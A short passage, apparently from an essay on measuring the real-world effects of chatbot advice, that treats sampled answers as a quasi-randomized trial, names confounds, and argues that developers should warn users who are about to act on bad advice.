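This option also keeps some of the benefits of a randomized trial, because a chatbot that samples its answers in effect draws each one at random from those it could have given. Everyone has the same 1% chance of getting an answer in the top 1% for their prompt, whatever their circumstances. If people who got those answers later do worse than people who got lower-ranked ones, the answers are the likely cause. The developer has to rank answers by the reward model's score, because a thumbs-up also depends on the person who gives it. The comparison also becomes unreliable if people asked for several answers and kept their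 favorite, or if the answer affected who replied to the follow-up.

Some of the people the developer contacts may still be about to act on bad advice. The developer should warn them, even though it then can't observe what the advice alone would have done.
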